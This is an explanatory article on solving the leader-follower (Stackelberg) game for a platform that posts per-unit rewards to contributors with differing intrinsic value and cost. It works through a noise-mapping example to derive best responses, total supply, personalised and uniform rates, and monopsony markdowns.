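# How a platform sets per-unit rewards for contributors who differ in intrinsic value and cost: solving the leader-follower game

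## The game and when it applies

In a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, one party commits to an action, and the others observe it before choosing their own. Economists first used the model for rival firms, but it also fits a platform that pays many people for small pieces of work. The platform announces a reward for each unit of work, and contributors decide how much to do. Some of them care about the work and others do it only for the money, and the same unit takes some people more time and effort than others. The platform looks for the rate that leaves it best off after contributors respond.

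Engineers use the model for mobile crowdsensing, where people's phones collect measurements for a central service. *A Stackelberg Game Approach Towards Socially-Aware Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing* (2018) describes a two-stage game in which the service provider sets the reward, and each phone user then sees it and chooses how much to participate. The provider may set one reward for everyone or a separate one for each user.

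### A platform with three contributors

Suppose a platform builds a map of street noise. The platform is the leader, and it pays contributors, the followers, a reward of r dollars for each hour of sound their phones record. Each hour is worth p = $10 to the platform (the unit value), so the platform keeps p − r per hour, which economists call the markdown. Contributor i chooses an effort x_i, here the number of hours recorded in a week.

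Each contributor weighs the pay and the intrinsic value of the work against its cost. The intrinsic value a_i is what an hour of recording is worth to contributor i apart from the pay, in dollars. The cost of an hour starts at k_i, the unit cost, and rises at a rate b_i, the curvature, as the hours add up and spare time runs short. The reservation rate ρ_i = k_i − a_i is the reward above which contributor i starts to record, and the response slope s_i = 1/b_i is the number of extra hours contributor i records for one more dollar per hour.

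| Contributor | a_i | k_i | b_i | ρ_i | s_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $3 | 1 | −$2 | 1 |
| 2 | $2 | $4 | 1 | $2 | 1 |
| 3 | $0 | $6 | 0.5 | $6 | 2 |

Contributor 1 campaigns against traffic noise and would record a little for nothing, which is what a negative reservation rate means. Contributor 3 has no interest in noise and will not start below $6, but has plenty of free time and responds strongly after that. Their replies to four possible rates look like this:

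| Rate r | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Total hours | Platform's gain, (10 − r) × hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | $20 |
| $3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | $42 |
| $5 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | $50 |
| $8 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | $40 |

The contributors who supply positive effort at a given rate form the active set: contributors 1 and 2 at $5, all three at $8.

### Solving from the last move

A best response is the choice that leaves a contributor best off, given the rate and what the other contributors do. At $5 an hour, contributor 2's best response is 3 hours, because a fourth hour would bring $5 in pay and $2 in satisfaction but cost between $7 and $8 in time and trouble.

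A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which everybody's choice is a best response to everybody else's. The three contributors on the noise map do not affect one another, so each row of the table is a Nash equilibrium among them. Suppose instead that contributors do interact. The platform pays a fixed sum for a recording of one street and splits it if two neighbours both record, and recording costs each neighbour $4. If the sum is $6, a half share does not cover the cost, so in each of the two equilibria without randomizing, one neighbour records and the other stays home. If the sum is $10, both record because a half share exceeds the cost.

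Backward induction means solving the last move first, then using that answer to solve the move before it. Suppose the platform may post only $3, $5 or $8. The contributors move last, and the table gives their replies. With those replies, the platform would gain $42, $50 or $40 respectively, so it posts $5. A survey, *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (2015), illustrates the same reasoning with two law firms that each charge a low or a high price. If the leading firm charges a low price, its rival does better by charging a high one (a payoff of 5 against 2), and the leader gets 6. The leader gets only 4 if it charges a high price, so it charges a low one.

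Subgame perfection rules out empty threats. A subgame is whatever remains to be played after a given move, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a plan for every player that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that follow rates the platform never posts. Suppose all three contributors declare that they will record nothing for less than $8. If the platform believes them, $8 is its best rate, because it earns $40 there and nothing at lower rates. Each player's plan is then a best response to the others', so the plans form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. They are not subgame perfect, because if the platform posted $5 anyway, contributors 1 and 2 would do best by recording 7 and 3 hours. The subgame perfect outcome on the three-rate menu is a rate of $5, with 7, 3 and 0 hours recorded. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of the reward that is best for the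 leader given the followers' best responses, together with those responses.

### What the first move is worth

If the platform instead fixed its rate in secret while the contributors chose their hours, it would do best to pay nothing whatever hours they recorded, because a higher rate could not bring in more data. The contributors would expect this, so contributor 1 would record 2 hours, the others would record none, and the platform would earn $20. Posting the rate first raises that to $50, because the platform can then account for how the rate affects the contributors' hours.

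If followers have exactly one best reply to each move, a leader does at least as well by going first as it would in the simultaneous game, because it can announce the action it would have taken there and get the same reply. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a version of this for two-player games in which the follower may be indifferent between replies, but found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. Having many contributors causes no difficulty if they do not affect one another, since each responds to the rate alone and the platform in effect faces one large follower. The two neighbours are harder to handle because at $6 there are two equilibria between them, and if one neighbour has a better phone, the platform cares which equilibrium occurs.

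### From rival firms to posted rewards

The model comes from *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934), by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The book's central case is a market with two sellers, which Antoine Augustin Cournot had analysed in 1838 by assuming that each firm takes the other's output as given. Von Stackelberg asked what happens if one firm moves first, knowing that the other will adapt.

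Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the market price is $12 minus the number of units they sell between them. If each takes the other's output as given, both produce 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If one firm commits to 6 units first, the other's best response is 3. The price falls to $3, and the leader earns $18 and the follower $9. This works only if the leader can't change its choice, because once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would earn more by cutting back to 4.5. The economist Eric Maskin, in a comment on the English edition of von Stackelberg's book, credits the model with anticipating subgame perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1965.

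Von Stackelberg was less interested in the stable outcome than in how rarely firms would reach it. Triffin summarizes his argument in *Monopolistic Competition and General Equilibrium Theory*. A stable result needs one firm that gains by leading and another that gains by following, but more often both want the same role. Each then tries to convince the other that it will not give way, and both end up worse off than if they had accepted the lesser role. The loser can also reopen the fight at any time. The book's last chapter discusses state control as a remedy and ends with a model of fascist corporative markets.

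The platform is usually the leader and the contributors are the followers, because the platform can post a rate to thousands of people and no single contributor is large enough to post their own.

Setting a reward also affects the follower differently from setting a quantity. When the leading firm produces more, the price its rival receives falls, so in the example the leader gains $2 and the rival loses $7. By contrast, a higher reward makes contributors better off and leads them to put in more effort. The posted $5 benefits both sides compared with the secret rate. Contributor 1 could still record just 2 hours and would now get $10 for them.

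The platform could also fix the quantity, by asking for 10 hours a week and paying whatever single rate brings them in. For the noise map, this is equivalent to setting the rate, because total hours rise steadily with the rate and only $5 yields 10 hours. The equivalence fails when the platform has rivals. Triffin notes that a seller among competing sellers gets different results from fixing a price than from fixing a quantity. Competition on price alone can lead to the perfectly competitive outcome, but in the model of Kreps and Scheinkman's *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, firms that choose how much to produce before competing on price reach Cournot's outcome. A platform with competitors therefore cannot assume that conclusions from the quantity game apply to it.

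### What the model needs

The platform must be able to count effort and pay for it by the unit. Hours of recording meet this condition fairly well because the phone logs them, although it also logs hours when left in a drawer. Reviews and views meet it less well. Paying per review rewards the number of reviews, so the platform needs separate checks to get careful ones.

Contributors also have to see the rate before they choose. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's advantage. If contributors are certain that the platform posts $5, they attribute any other figure on the screen to a glitch and work the same hours. The platform can then lower the rate without losing any hours, so $5 was never an equilibrium. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that the advantage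 similarly disappears when checking the rate takes a little effort, because a contributor who is already sure of the rate will not bother to check it.

Two papers make these results less worrying. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on players not randomizing. If they can randomize, the game always has an equilibrium close to von Stackelberg's when the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's prediction in the laboratory, using four versions of a game like his with signals of varying quality, and found no support for it among experienced players. Contributors observe a rate printed beside the "start recording" button about as reliably as they can observe anything, so the worry seems more serious for a bonus formula buried in the terms of service.

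The most demanding condition is that the platform keeps to the rate it posts. Suppose it posts $5 an hour, receives 10 hours of work, and can then change the rate. The work is already done, so paying nothing raises its gain from $50 to $100. But contributors who expect this will work as if the rate were zero. The platform then gets only contributor 1's 2 unpaid hours and gains $20, which is $30 less than if it had to keep the $5 rate.

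A subtler version of the problem arises when the platform pays for past work in full but lets that work influence the next rate. If contributor 1 records 7 hours at $5, the platform learns that they would have worked for much less. Contributor 1 therefore has a reason to record fewer hours now to protect later pay. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it has long occurred in factories that paid by the piece. Carmichael and MacLeod (2000) describe how firms cut the piece rate once workers earn too much, and how workers hold back output and keep good ideas to themselves. Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, proved that no pay scheme of any kind stops workers from restricting output when the firm can observe neither the difficulty of the job nor the worker's effort, and neither side can commit to future behaviour.

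*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) estimates the effect at a tree-planting company. Planters first worked two blocks of land at a fixed 16 cents a tree. On two matched blocks, the manager started them at the same rate but promised to raise it retroactively if output over the first days fell short of the earlier level. Output dropped by 19% overall, by about 15% on a short block and about 40% on a longer one, where a raise would have applied to more days. The crews were small, with 15 planters on the short block and 8 on the long one, and the drop on the short block is statistically significant only after adjustment for weather and differences between planters. The planters were trying to get a raise rather than avoid a cut, but the mechanism is the same. When current output affects the future rate, people stop choosing the hours that are best for them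 at the current rate.

Complete collapse is not inevitable, though. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, ran experiments in which employers could promise a bonus that nobody could force them to pay. When some players were fair-minded, this promise motivated workers better than an enforceable incentive contract, although standard theory predicts that it is worthless. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) put the share of employers who chose the bonus promise at roughly 90%. Fairness and reputation can evidently substitute in part for a binding commitment, but it is much less clear that they would do so for a platform that pays thousands of strangers through software.

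Finally, the model assumes that contributors don't bargain and that each either accepts the posted rate or declines it. If the three contributors on the noise map could sign a binding pact to record nothing below $8, their threat would be credible, the platform would do best to pay $8, and the contributors would in effect be the leaders. Real cases can mix the two arrangements. *When Piece Rates Work*, a study of cotton spinning in Lancashire, describes workers and firms who negotiated lists of standard piece rates. Community standards enforced the lists, and firms refrained from cutting rates and workers from slacking. The leader-follower model would not explain how high those rates were, since the two sides bargained over them, but it could still describe how much a spinner chose to produce once the list was fixed.

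### The order of work

Where these conditions hold, a platform can solve the game in a fixed order. It first writes down the payoffs, meaning what each party gains from any combination of rate and hours. From the contributors' payoffs it derives their replies to every possible rate, not just the three on the menu above. It then puts those replies into its own payoff and chooses the rate. Finally, it has to check that a best rate exists and that the calculation has found it. Neither is guaranteed here, because the trend in the platform's gain changes at $6, where contributor 3 joins. Harder versions of the game come next, in which contributors affect one another or the platform does not know each contributor's type, the pair (ρ_i, b_i). Outside a worked example, someone also has to measure the inputs, including the reservation rates.

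## Deriving each contributor's best response

A contributor's reply to a posted rate depends on what the work brings in and what it costs. If contributor i records for x hours a week at r dollars an hour, the week's recording is worth u_i dollars to them, where

u_i = (a_i + r − k_i)x − (b_i/2)x²

The pay is rx and the intrinsic value of the work is a_i x. The cost k_i x is constant per hour and covers things like battery, mobile data and the nuisance of carrying a phone with its microphone on. The last term is a cost that grows faster than the hours do, because each further hour costs b_i dollars more than the one before.

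Suppose the platform opens a second noise map in a larger city and three new people sign up, called contributors 1, 2 and 3 from here on. An hour of recording is again worth $10 to the platform.

| Contributor | a_i | k_i | b_i | ρ_i = k_i − a_i | s_i = 1/b_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 | $4 | 1 | −$2 | 1 |
| 2 | $3 | $5 | 0.5 | $2 | 2 |
| 3 | $1 | $7 | 0.25 | $6 | 4 |

They have the same reservation rates as the three people in the first city, but differ more in how strongly they respond to pay. Contributor 1 cares most about noise and has the least free time, while Contributor 3 again cares least and has the most.

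At $8 an hour, contributor 2 gains 8 + 3 − 5 = $6 per hour before the rising part of the cost. The net gain is 60 − 25 = $35 for ten hours, 72 − 36 = $36 for twelve, and 84 − 49 = $35 for fourteen, so twelve hours is the best choice.

### What intrinsic value covers

The intrinsic value a_i represents every benefit of the work that the platform does not pay for. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) pools 41 studies of why people contribute to open source software and similar projects. Apart from money, the motives it lists are enjoyment, a need for the product or a wish to return help, recognition from peers, skills and job prospects, a sense of belonging, and a wish to help others.

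All of these belong in a_i. Psychologists use "intrinsic" more narrowly, for activities that are rewarding in themselves, so Omidmand and Nosratabadi group reputation and career with pay as extrinsic. For the platform, the relevant distinction is whether a benefit comes out of its own budget, and a contributor's improved reputation does not. The study also examines people's belief in their own ability, which fits better on the cost side of the payoff because a skilled contributor finds the same hour of work easier.

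A contributor's intrinsic value can come from using the result. For example, a resident may record traffic noise because they need the figures for a complaint to the council. In the traffic example in *A Stackelberg Game Approach Towards Socially-Aware Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing*, drivers who report their speed more often get more accurate information about the road they are on.

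The platform can influence a_i. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that reputation is associated with effort mainly on platforms that display points, ranks or badges. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2004) model motivation as depending on the match between worker and employer, so the same teacher or doctor values success more in an organisation whose mission they share. Contributor 1's $6 might be much lower if the platform sold the noise data to estate agents.

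It is less obvious whether a_i should rise with p, the value of an hour to the platform. If contributors cared about the platform's gain, they would work harder when their work was worth more to it. DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, tested this with 446 temporary workers who stuffed envelopes, mostly for charities. The workers produced 10% more when the charity used the envelopes than in paid training rounds, where the envelopes were thrown away. But when a donor promised to match donations, which doubled what each envelope raised, output rose by a statistically insignificant 1.6%. The workers apparently valued contributing without much regard for how much it was worth, which supports treating a_i as independent of p.

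We express a_i in money so that we can add it to the pay. It equals the largest pay cut a contributor would accept to do this work instead of equally tiring work that means nothing to them. Contributor 1 would be as happy to record for the noise map at $2 an hour as to make the same recordings for a pointless project at $8.

Converting payoffs to dollars hides the fact that a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, therefore give each person one weight on the good deed and another on money. Dividing a person's payoff by their weight on money converts it to dollars. If a dollar came to matter twice as much to contributor 3, then a_3, k_3 and b_3 would all halve. The reservation rate would fall from $6 to $3 and the response slope would rise from 4 to 8, even though contributor 3 would find the work just as interesting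 and tiring as before.

The payoff also treats a_i as fixed when the rate changes, although rewards can sometimes weaken intrinsic motivation. Leaving a_i out would be worse. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) paid about 9,800 people a flat $1 to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied the bonus for each point scored. People who got no bonus still pressed the keys, whereas the model without an intrinsic reward per point would have predicted no presses.

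### From payoff to best response

The derivative of the payoff with respect to x gives the gain from working slightly more:

du_i/dx = a_i + r − k_i − b_i x = r − ρ_i − b_i x

While this is positive, the contributor is better off carrying on, and once it is negative they have done too much. It equals zero at

x = (r − ρ_i)/b_i = s_i(r − ρ_i)

The second derivative is −b_i, which is negative at every x, so the payoff curve bends downwards and this point is its only peak.

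Effort cannot fall below zero, though. If the rate is lower than ρ_i, the derivative is negative at x = 0 and falls further from there, so the first minute of work already loses money and the contributor does nothing. At $4, the formula would give contributor 3 a meaningless 4 × (4 − 6) = −8 hours, and the true reply is 0. One expression covers both cases:

x_i = s_i · max(0, r − ρ_i)

Candogan, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2011), in *Optimal Pricing in Networks with Externalities*, derive the same kind of best response, including the corner at zero, for customers who choose how much of a service to buy at a posted price. Their model differs in that a price lowers the chosen quantity, whereas a reward raises it, and customers buy more when the people who influence them buy more.

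A rearranged payoff shows how much a contributor loses by not choosing exactly the best effort. For any rate above ρ_i,

u_i = s_i(r − ρ_i)²/2 − (b_i/2)(x − s_i(r − ρ_i))²

The first term is the most the contributor can get out of the week. The second is the loss from working some other number of hours, and it grows with the square of the distance from the best response. At $8, contributor 1's best response is 10 hours, and working two hours more or less costs them $2. Contributor 3's best response is 8 hours, and the same error costs only 50 cents. A contributor whose best response rises steeply with the reward has little reason to get the hours exactly right, so contributor 3's actual hours will probably vary more widely around the formula's value.

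Fixed payments drop out of the derivative. The lump sum in DellaVigna, List and colleagues' model has no direct effect on effort because the worker gets it whatever they do. By this logic, a $20 joining bonus would not add any hours to the noise map. In one of their experiments, however, the researchers gave some workers an unexpected $15 before asking whether they would stay on unpaid, and these workers stayed 5.6 minutes longer on average than workers who got no gift. The researchers read this as a change in how workers felt about the employer, which in the noise-map payoff would raise a_i. Pay had a larger effect, with an offer of 25 cents a minute adding about 13 minutes.

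### Two numbers for each contributor

The platform needs only the reservation rate ρ_i and the response slope s_i to predict what contributor i will do. Intrinsic value and unit cost enter the payoff only through the difference k_i − a_i. Contributor 2, with an intrinsic value of $3 and a unit cost of $5, therefore behaves like an otherwise identical contributor with no intrinsic value and a unit cost of $2. Both work the same hours at every reward rate, so the platform cannot tell them apart by observing their hours. Bénabou and Tirole similarly note that a person's joy in giving has the same effect on their choice as a lower cost of taking part.

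One dollar of intrinsic value therefore has the same effect on contribution as one dollar of pay. In Besley and Ghatak's model, where the cost of effort is half its square, a worker's effort equals the bonus plus the worker's motivation. For the noise map, an app that made recording $1 an hour less bothersome would bring in 2 more hours a week from contributor 2, as would a $1 rise in the hourly rate, but the app would leave the rate unchanged.

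The intrinsic value of an hour may also fade as a contributor records more hours, because the novelty wears off or because the resident with the complaint already has enough evidence. If the total intrinsic value of x hours is a_i x − (d_i/2)x², where d_i measures how fast the value fades, then the derivative of the payoff becomes r − ρ_i − (b_i + d_i)x. The best response has the same form as before, with a slope of 1/(b_i + d_i). Contributor 1's best response is therefore the same whether its curvature of 1 comes entirely from rising cost or is made up of 0.6 from rising cost and 0.4 from fading interest.

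In the crowdsensing model of *A Stackelberg Game Approach*, all the curvature comes from intrinsic value. Each additional unit of effort gives a phone user less intrinsic value than the last, while the cost per unit is constant and the same for all users. The paper writes the quadratic term without the factor of 1/2, so its coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a curvature of 1 in u_i. An appendix replaces the constant unit cost with a total cost proportional to the square of effort, and the two quadratic coefficients then add in the best response, as b_i and d_i do.

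As a side effect of that change, anybody who sees some value in the work contributes at any positive reward, because the first moment of work costs nothing under a purely quadratic cost. The constant cost k_i allows people to stay out.

### Total supply

The three best responses on the second noise map are as follows:

| Rate r | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
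| $4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| $8 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 30 |

Total weekly hours, plotted against the rate, form a line made of three straight pieces. The line starts at 2 hours when the rate is $0 and rises by 1 hour per dollar, because only contributor 1 is working. At $2 it reaches 4 hours and contributor 2 joins. It then rises by 3 hours per dollar, the sum of the two contributors' slopes, and reaches 16 hours at $6. There contributor 3 joins, and the line rises by 7 hours per dollar to 30 hours at $8.

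Each kink is at a contributor's reservation rate, and the supply line always gets steeper there because that contributor's slope is added to the sum. With thousands of contributors, the kinks would be too small to see and supply would look like a smooth curve.

Between two kinks, the active contributors together respond like a single contributor whose slope is the sum of their slopes and whose reservation rate is the average of their rates, weighted by slope. Between $2 and $6, contributors 1 and 2 act as one contributor with a slope of 3 and a reservation rate of about $0.67. Above $6, all three act as one with a slope of 7 and a reservation rate of about $3.71, although contributor 3 would not work for less than $6.

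The ranking of contributors by hours recorded changes as the rate rises. Contributor 1 records the most at low rates. Contributor 2 catches up at $6, when both record 8 hours, and contributor 3 catches up with contributor 2 at $10, when both record 16. The most enthusiastic contributors start at the lowest rates, so a noise map that pays little will mostly cover the streets where campaigners live. At high rates, the contributors with time to spare record the most.

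### Other cost curves

The quadratic cost is a choice, and other curves give different replies.

If the cost of an hour does not rise as the contributor works more, b_i is zero and the payoff is (r − ρ_i)x, so every hour is worth the same to them. Below the reservation rate they do nothing, above it they want to work unlimited hours, and exactly at it they are indifferent to how much they work. The model therefore needs a capacity limit to give a sensible answer, such as the battery of a phone or the number of free hours in a week. With a limit of 20 hours each, the three contributors would supply 20 hours in total at any rate between $0 and $2, 40 hours between $2 and $6, and 60 hours above that, so raising the rate from $3 to $5 would add no hours.

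All-or-nothing responses suit decisions that people make once, such as whether to hand over a dataset. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies how a platform should divide a budget among outside contributors, who take part only if the payment exceeds their private cost of opting in. Opting in can also carry a cost in addition to the cost of the hours worked. Suppose contributor 2 needs a data plan for $4 a week before recording anything. At a rate of r, their maximum weekly gain before paying for the plan is (r − 2)² dollars, which covers the plan only if the rate is at least $4. Contributor 2 now works no hours at rates below $4 and starts with 4 hours at that rate, so total supply has a jump instead of a kink.

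A straight total supply line does not show that individual contributors have quadratic costs. If a thousand people each have one free hour, and their reservation rates are spaced evenly between $0 and $10 an hour, each extra dollar in the rate adds 100 hours of work, even though each person works either the full hour or not at all. DellaVigna, List and colleagues offered temporary workers up to an hour of extra work after a two-hour job. The workers stayed 2.5 minutes on average for no pay, 15.6 minutes for 25 cents a minute and 29.9 minutes for 50 cents, which is close to a straight line. Those averages could come from many people each staying somewhat longer as pay rose, or from a growing share staying for the whole hour. A platform that pays everyone the same rate can use the same supply line in both cases because it needs only the total, but a platform that wants to set personalised rates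 has to know how individuals respond.

A power cost lets the reply bend. It replaces (b_i/2)x² with b_i x^(1+1/ε)/(1 + 1/ε), and the best response above the reservation rate becomes

x_i = ((r − ρ_i)/b_i)^ε

The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort with respect to the gap between the rate and the reservation rate, so when the gap grows by 1%, effort grows by about ε%. When ε = 1, the cost is quadratic and effort rises linearly with the gap. If ε is below 1, each dollar added to the rate brings in less work than the one before.

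Before running their key-pressing experiment, DellaVigna and Pope chose a power cost and also considered an exponential cost, under which the elasticity falls as effort rises. The choice matters because output did not rise in proportion to the bonus. A bonus of 1 cent per 100 points raised output by 33% over no bonus, and a bonus of 10 cents raised it by only another 7%. If output had risen linearly with the bonus, the 10-cent bonus would have raised it by 330%. Key-pressing speed has a physical limit, and the researchers had concluded from a pilot that scoring more than 3,500 points in ten minutes was impossible.

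Candogan and colleagues justify the quadratic form on the grounds that it keeps the analysis tractable and is a good second-order approximation of other payoffs that bend downwards, meaning that it can match their height, slope and bend at any one point. With this form, we can solve for the best responses by hand for any number of contributors. It remains a common choice. For example, *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (2026), a leader-follower model of an AI platform that takes a commission from developers, uses a quadratic cost of developer effort to work out the best commission.

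The approximation is good only near the point it matches. For example, a contributor with a power cost, a reservation rate of $2, ε = 0.5 and b = 1/8 records 4 hours at $4, and a small increase in the rate adds hours at 1 per dollar. The straight line that matches the hours and slope at $4 has a reservation rate of $0 rather than the true $2.

| Rate r | True hours (power cost) | Hours on the straight line |
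|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0 | 2 |
| $3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| $4 | 4 | 4 |
| $5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| $8 | 6.9 | 8 |

The line is nearly correct for rates within a dollar of $4. At $8 it overestimates the contributor's work by an hour, and at very low rates it predicts that the contributor will still work, although they actually stop at $2. A platform that estimates ρ_i from behaviour near its current rate can rely on the estimate for small changes in pay, but should not use it to predict who will quit after a large cut.

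### What survives a change of form

Several conclusions hold for any cost C_i(x) whose marginal cost, the cost of a little more work, keeps rising without limit. DellaVigna, List and colleagues use this general version. The contributor works until the marginal cost equals r + a_i. Since the marginal cost passes through each value only once, there is exactly one best response, and a higher rate never lowers it. A dollar of intrinsic value still has the same effect as a dollar of pay. The reservation rate still exists and equals the marginal cost of the first moment of work minus a_i.

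The response slope is no longer constant. In general, it equals one divided by the rate at which marginal cost is rising, so it depends on how much the contributor is already doing. A platform that measured s_i at a reward of $4 would have to measure it again at $8.

The kinks in total supply also depend on the form of the cost function. With a power cost and ε = 2, a new contributor's supply rises so gradually at first that the total supply curve has no kink. With ε = 0.5, it rises so steeply at first that the curve is vertical at the point where they join.

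The payoff also treats every dollar as equally valuable, however many the contributor has already earned. Someone who records only to cover a $40 phone bill would work 10 hours at $4 an hour and 5 hours at $8, so a higher rate would reduce their work. No choice of b_i or ε can produce this response, because it comes from the value of money rather than from cost. Changing the cost curve also can't capture contributors whose responses depend on what others do, since x_i depends only on the rate.

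## Choosing the reward when values and costs are known

A platform that knows each contributor's reservation rate ρ_i and response slope s_i only has to find the rate that earns it the most. On the second noise map, where p = $10, its profit from contributor i is the markdown times the hours:

(p − r_i) · s_i(r_i − ρ_i)

### A separate rate for each contributor

If the platform can pay everybody differently, it can solve for one person at a time, because the contributors do not affect one another. Its profit from contributor i is zero at two rates. At r_i = p the platform pays out everything an hour is worth, and at r_i = ρ_i the contributor records nothing. Between the two, profit follows an upside-down parabola, which peaks halfway:

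r_i = (p + ρ_i)/2

| Contributor | ρ_i | Personalised rate r_i | Hours | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$2 | $4 | 6 | $36 |
| 2 | $2 | $6 | 8 | $32 |
| 3 | $6 | $8 | 8 | $16 |
| Total | | | 22 | $84 |

Since ρ_i = k_i − a_i, each extra dollar of intrinsic value a_i lowers a contributor's hourly rate by 50 cents, so the platform and the contributor share the benefit equally. Each extra dollar of unit cost k_i raises the rate by 50 cents. Contributors 1 and 2 have reservation rates $4 apart, so their hourly rates differ by $2.

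The profit-maximizing rate doesn't depend on curvature, because the slope s_i multiplies the whole profit expression and so makes the peak higher or lower without moving it. Contributor 3 responds to pay four times as strongly as contributor 1, but this has no effect on either rate.

The rate also depends on what the person's work is worth. If contributor 1 took more care and their recordings were worth $14 an hour, their rate would rise to (14 − 2)/2 = $6, the same as contributor 2's. The platform would not offer enough to attract a contributor with a reservation rate above $10. It would charge $1 an hour to an enthusiast with a reservation rate of −$12.

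The halfway rule comes from the quadratic cost. With the power cost, hours are proportional to (r_i − ρ_i)^β, where β is the exponent written ε in the last section, and the best rate is

r_i = (ρ_i + βp)/(1 + β)

Kline (2025) derives the same rule in *Labor Market Monopsony* for an employer whose supply of workers has this shape. If β = 1, it reduces to the halfway rule. If β = 0.5, so that extra pay brings in less and less work, contributor 1's rate drops to $2. The rate depends on the shape of the cost but still not on its scale.

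### One rate for everybody

Suppose the platform has to post one rate and all three contributors are active. They then act as the single contributor described in the last section, with a slope of S = Σ s_i = 7 and a reservation rate of

ρ̄ = Σ s_i ρ_i / S ≈ $3.71

The platform's profit is (p − r) · S(r − ρ̄), which is the same parabola as before, so the best rate is

r = (p + ρ̄)/2 ≈ $6.86

Each contributor's slope determines their weight in the average. Contributor 3 has four sevenths of the weight, which raises the single rate well above the $4 and $6 that the others would get on their own.

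At $6.86, the three contributors record 8.9, 9.7 and 3.4 hours. The total is again 22 hours, because the single rate is the slope-weighted mean of the three personalised rates. The platform keeps $3.14 an hour and earns $69.14.

The formula holds only for a fixed active set, so the platform has to check that the resulting reward is consistent with that set. In this example it is, because $6.86 is above contributor 3's reservation rate of $6.

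### The markdown for any supply curve

Total supply need not consist of straight lines. If X(r) is the total number of hours at rate r and X′(r) is the number of hours that an extra dollar adds, the profit (p − r)X(r) stops rising when (p − r)X′(r) = X(r), or

p = r + X(r)/X′(r)

The right-hand side is the full cost of one more hour. The platform pays r for that hour, and to attract it, the platform must also raise the rate by 1/X′ for all the hours it was already getting. At $6.86, one more hour requires a raise of about 14 cents on 22 hours, which costs $3.14. The hour therefore costs $10 in total, which equals its value to the platform.

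Economists call any employer that must pay more to get more labour a monopsonist, even if it has many competitors.

The condition is often written with the elasticity of supply, ε = rX′/X, which is the percentage by which total hours rise when the rate rises by 1%:

r/p = ε/(1 + ε)

At $6.86 the elasticity is about 2.18, so the platform pays 69% of what an hour is worth. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of research on employers' wage-setting power, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) restate the standard result that an employer who can set pay separately for two groups imposes a larger markdown on the less elastic group. The three contributors have elasticities of 0.67, 1.5 and 4 at their personalised rates. Contributor 1 has the lowest elasticity because many of their hours do not depend on pay.

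An elasticity estimated at today's rate does not directly give the best rate, because the elasticity usually changes with the rate. If the platform now pays $4 and gets 10 hours, and an extra dollar would add 3 hours, the elasticity is 1.2. Putting that into the elasticity rule gives $5.45, which is $1.41 below the true optimum.

The rule also describes what an employer could do, which may differ from what it does. In *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), the median direct estimate of the elasticity is 1.4, which implies that workers are paid 58% of what they produce. The paper's corrected figure implies that they are paid about 88%. Caldwell and colleagues stress that minimum wages, fairness norms and the effect of pay on effort can all keep an employer from using the power it has.

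Small errors in the rate reduce profit only slightly, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. If the platform rounds $6.86 up to $7, its profit falls by 14 cents a week. Caldwell and colleagues use the same flatness to explain why firms with wage-setting power often pay round-number wages.

#### When each further hour is worth less

A tenth recording of the same street is worth less than the first. If V(X) is the value of X hours to the platform and V′(X) is the value of one more, the condition becomes

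V′(X(r)) = r + X(r)/X′(r)

Suppose V(X) = 100√X, so that the 25th hour adds about $10. The platform can find the rate by bisection. It starts with one rate that is too low, here $6, and one that is too high, here $10, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the answer. At $8 the platform gets 30 hours, and one more hour would add $9.13 and cost $12.29, so the rate is too high. At $7 it gets 23 hours, and one more would add $10.43 and cost $10.29, so the rate is slightly too low. Nine halvings narrow the range to less than a cent, and the answer is $7.04.

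Bisection reliably finds the best rate only if the condition holds at a single rate. On the original map, with every hour worth $10, the condition holds at both $5.33 and $6.86 because supply becomes steeper when contributor 3 joins.

In *A Stackelberg Game Approach Towards Socially-Aware Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing*, each phone user's next unit is worth less the more that user has already done, so the response slope does affect the personalised rate. If each hour from contributor 3 is worth 25 cents less than their previous one, their best rate falls from $8 to $7.33, because the platform wants fewer hours from them.

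### What personalising is worth

Paying three rates instead of one raises the platform's profit from $69.14 to $84. The platform gets 22 hours of work either way, so the $14.86 gain comes entirely from paying contributors less.

To see where the gain comes from, rewrite the profit from contributor i at any rate r as

s_i(p − ρ_i)²/4 − s_i(r − r_i)²

The first term is the most the platform can earn from that person, and the second is what it loses by paying r instead of the personalised rate r_i. Adding up the losses at the single rate gives

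Σ s_i(r_i − r)² = 8.16 + 1.47 + 5.22 ≈ $14.86

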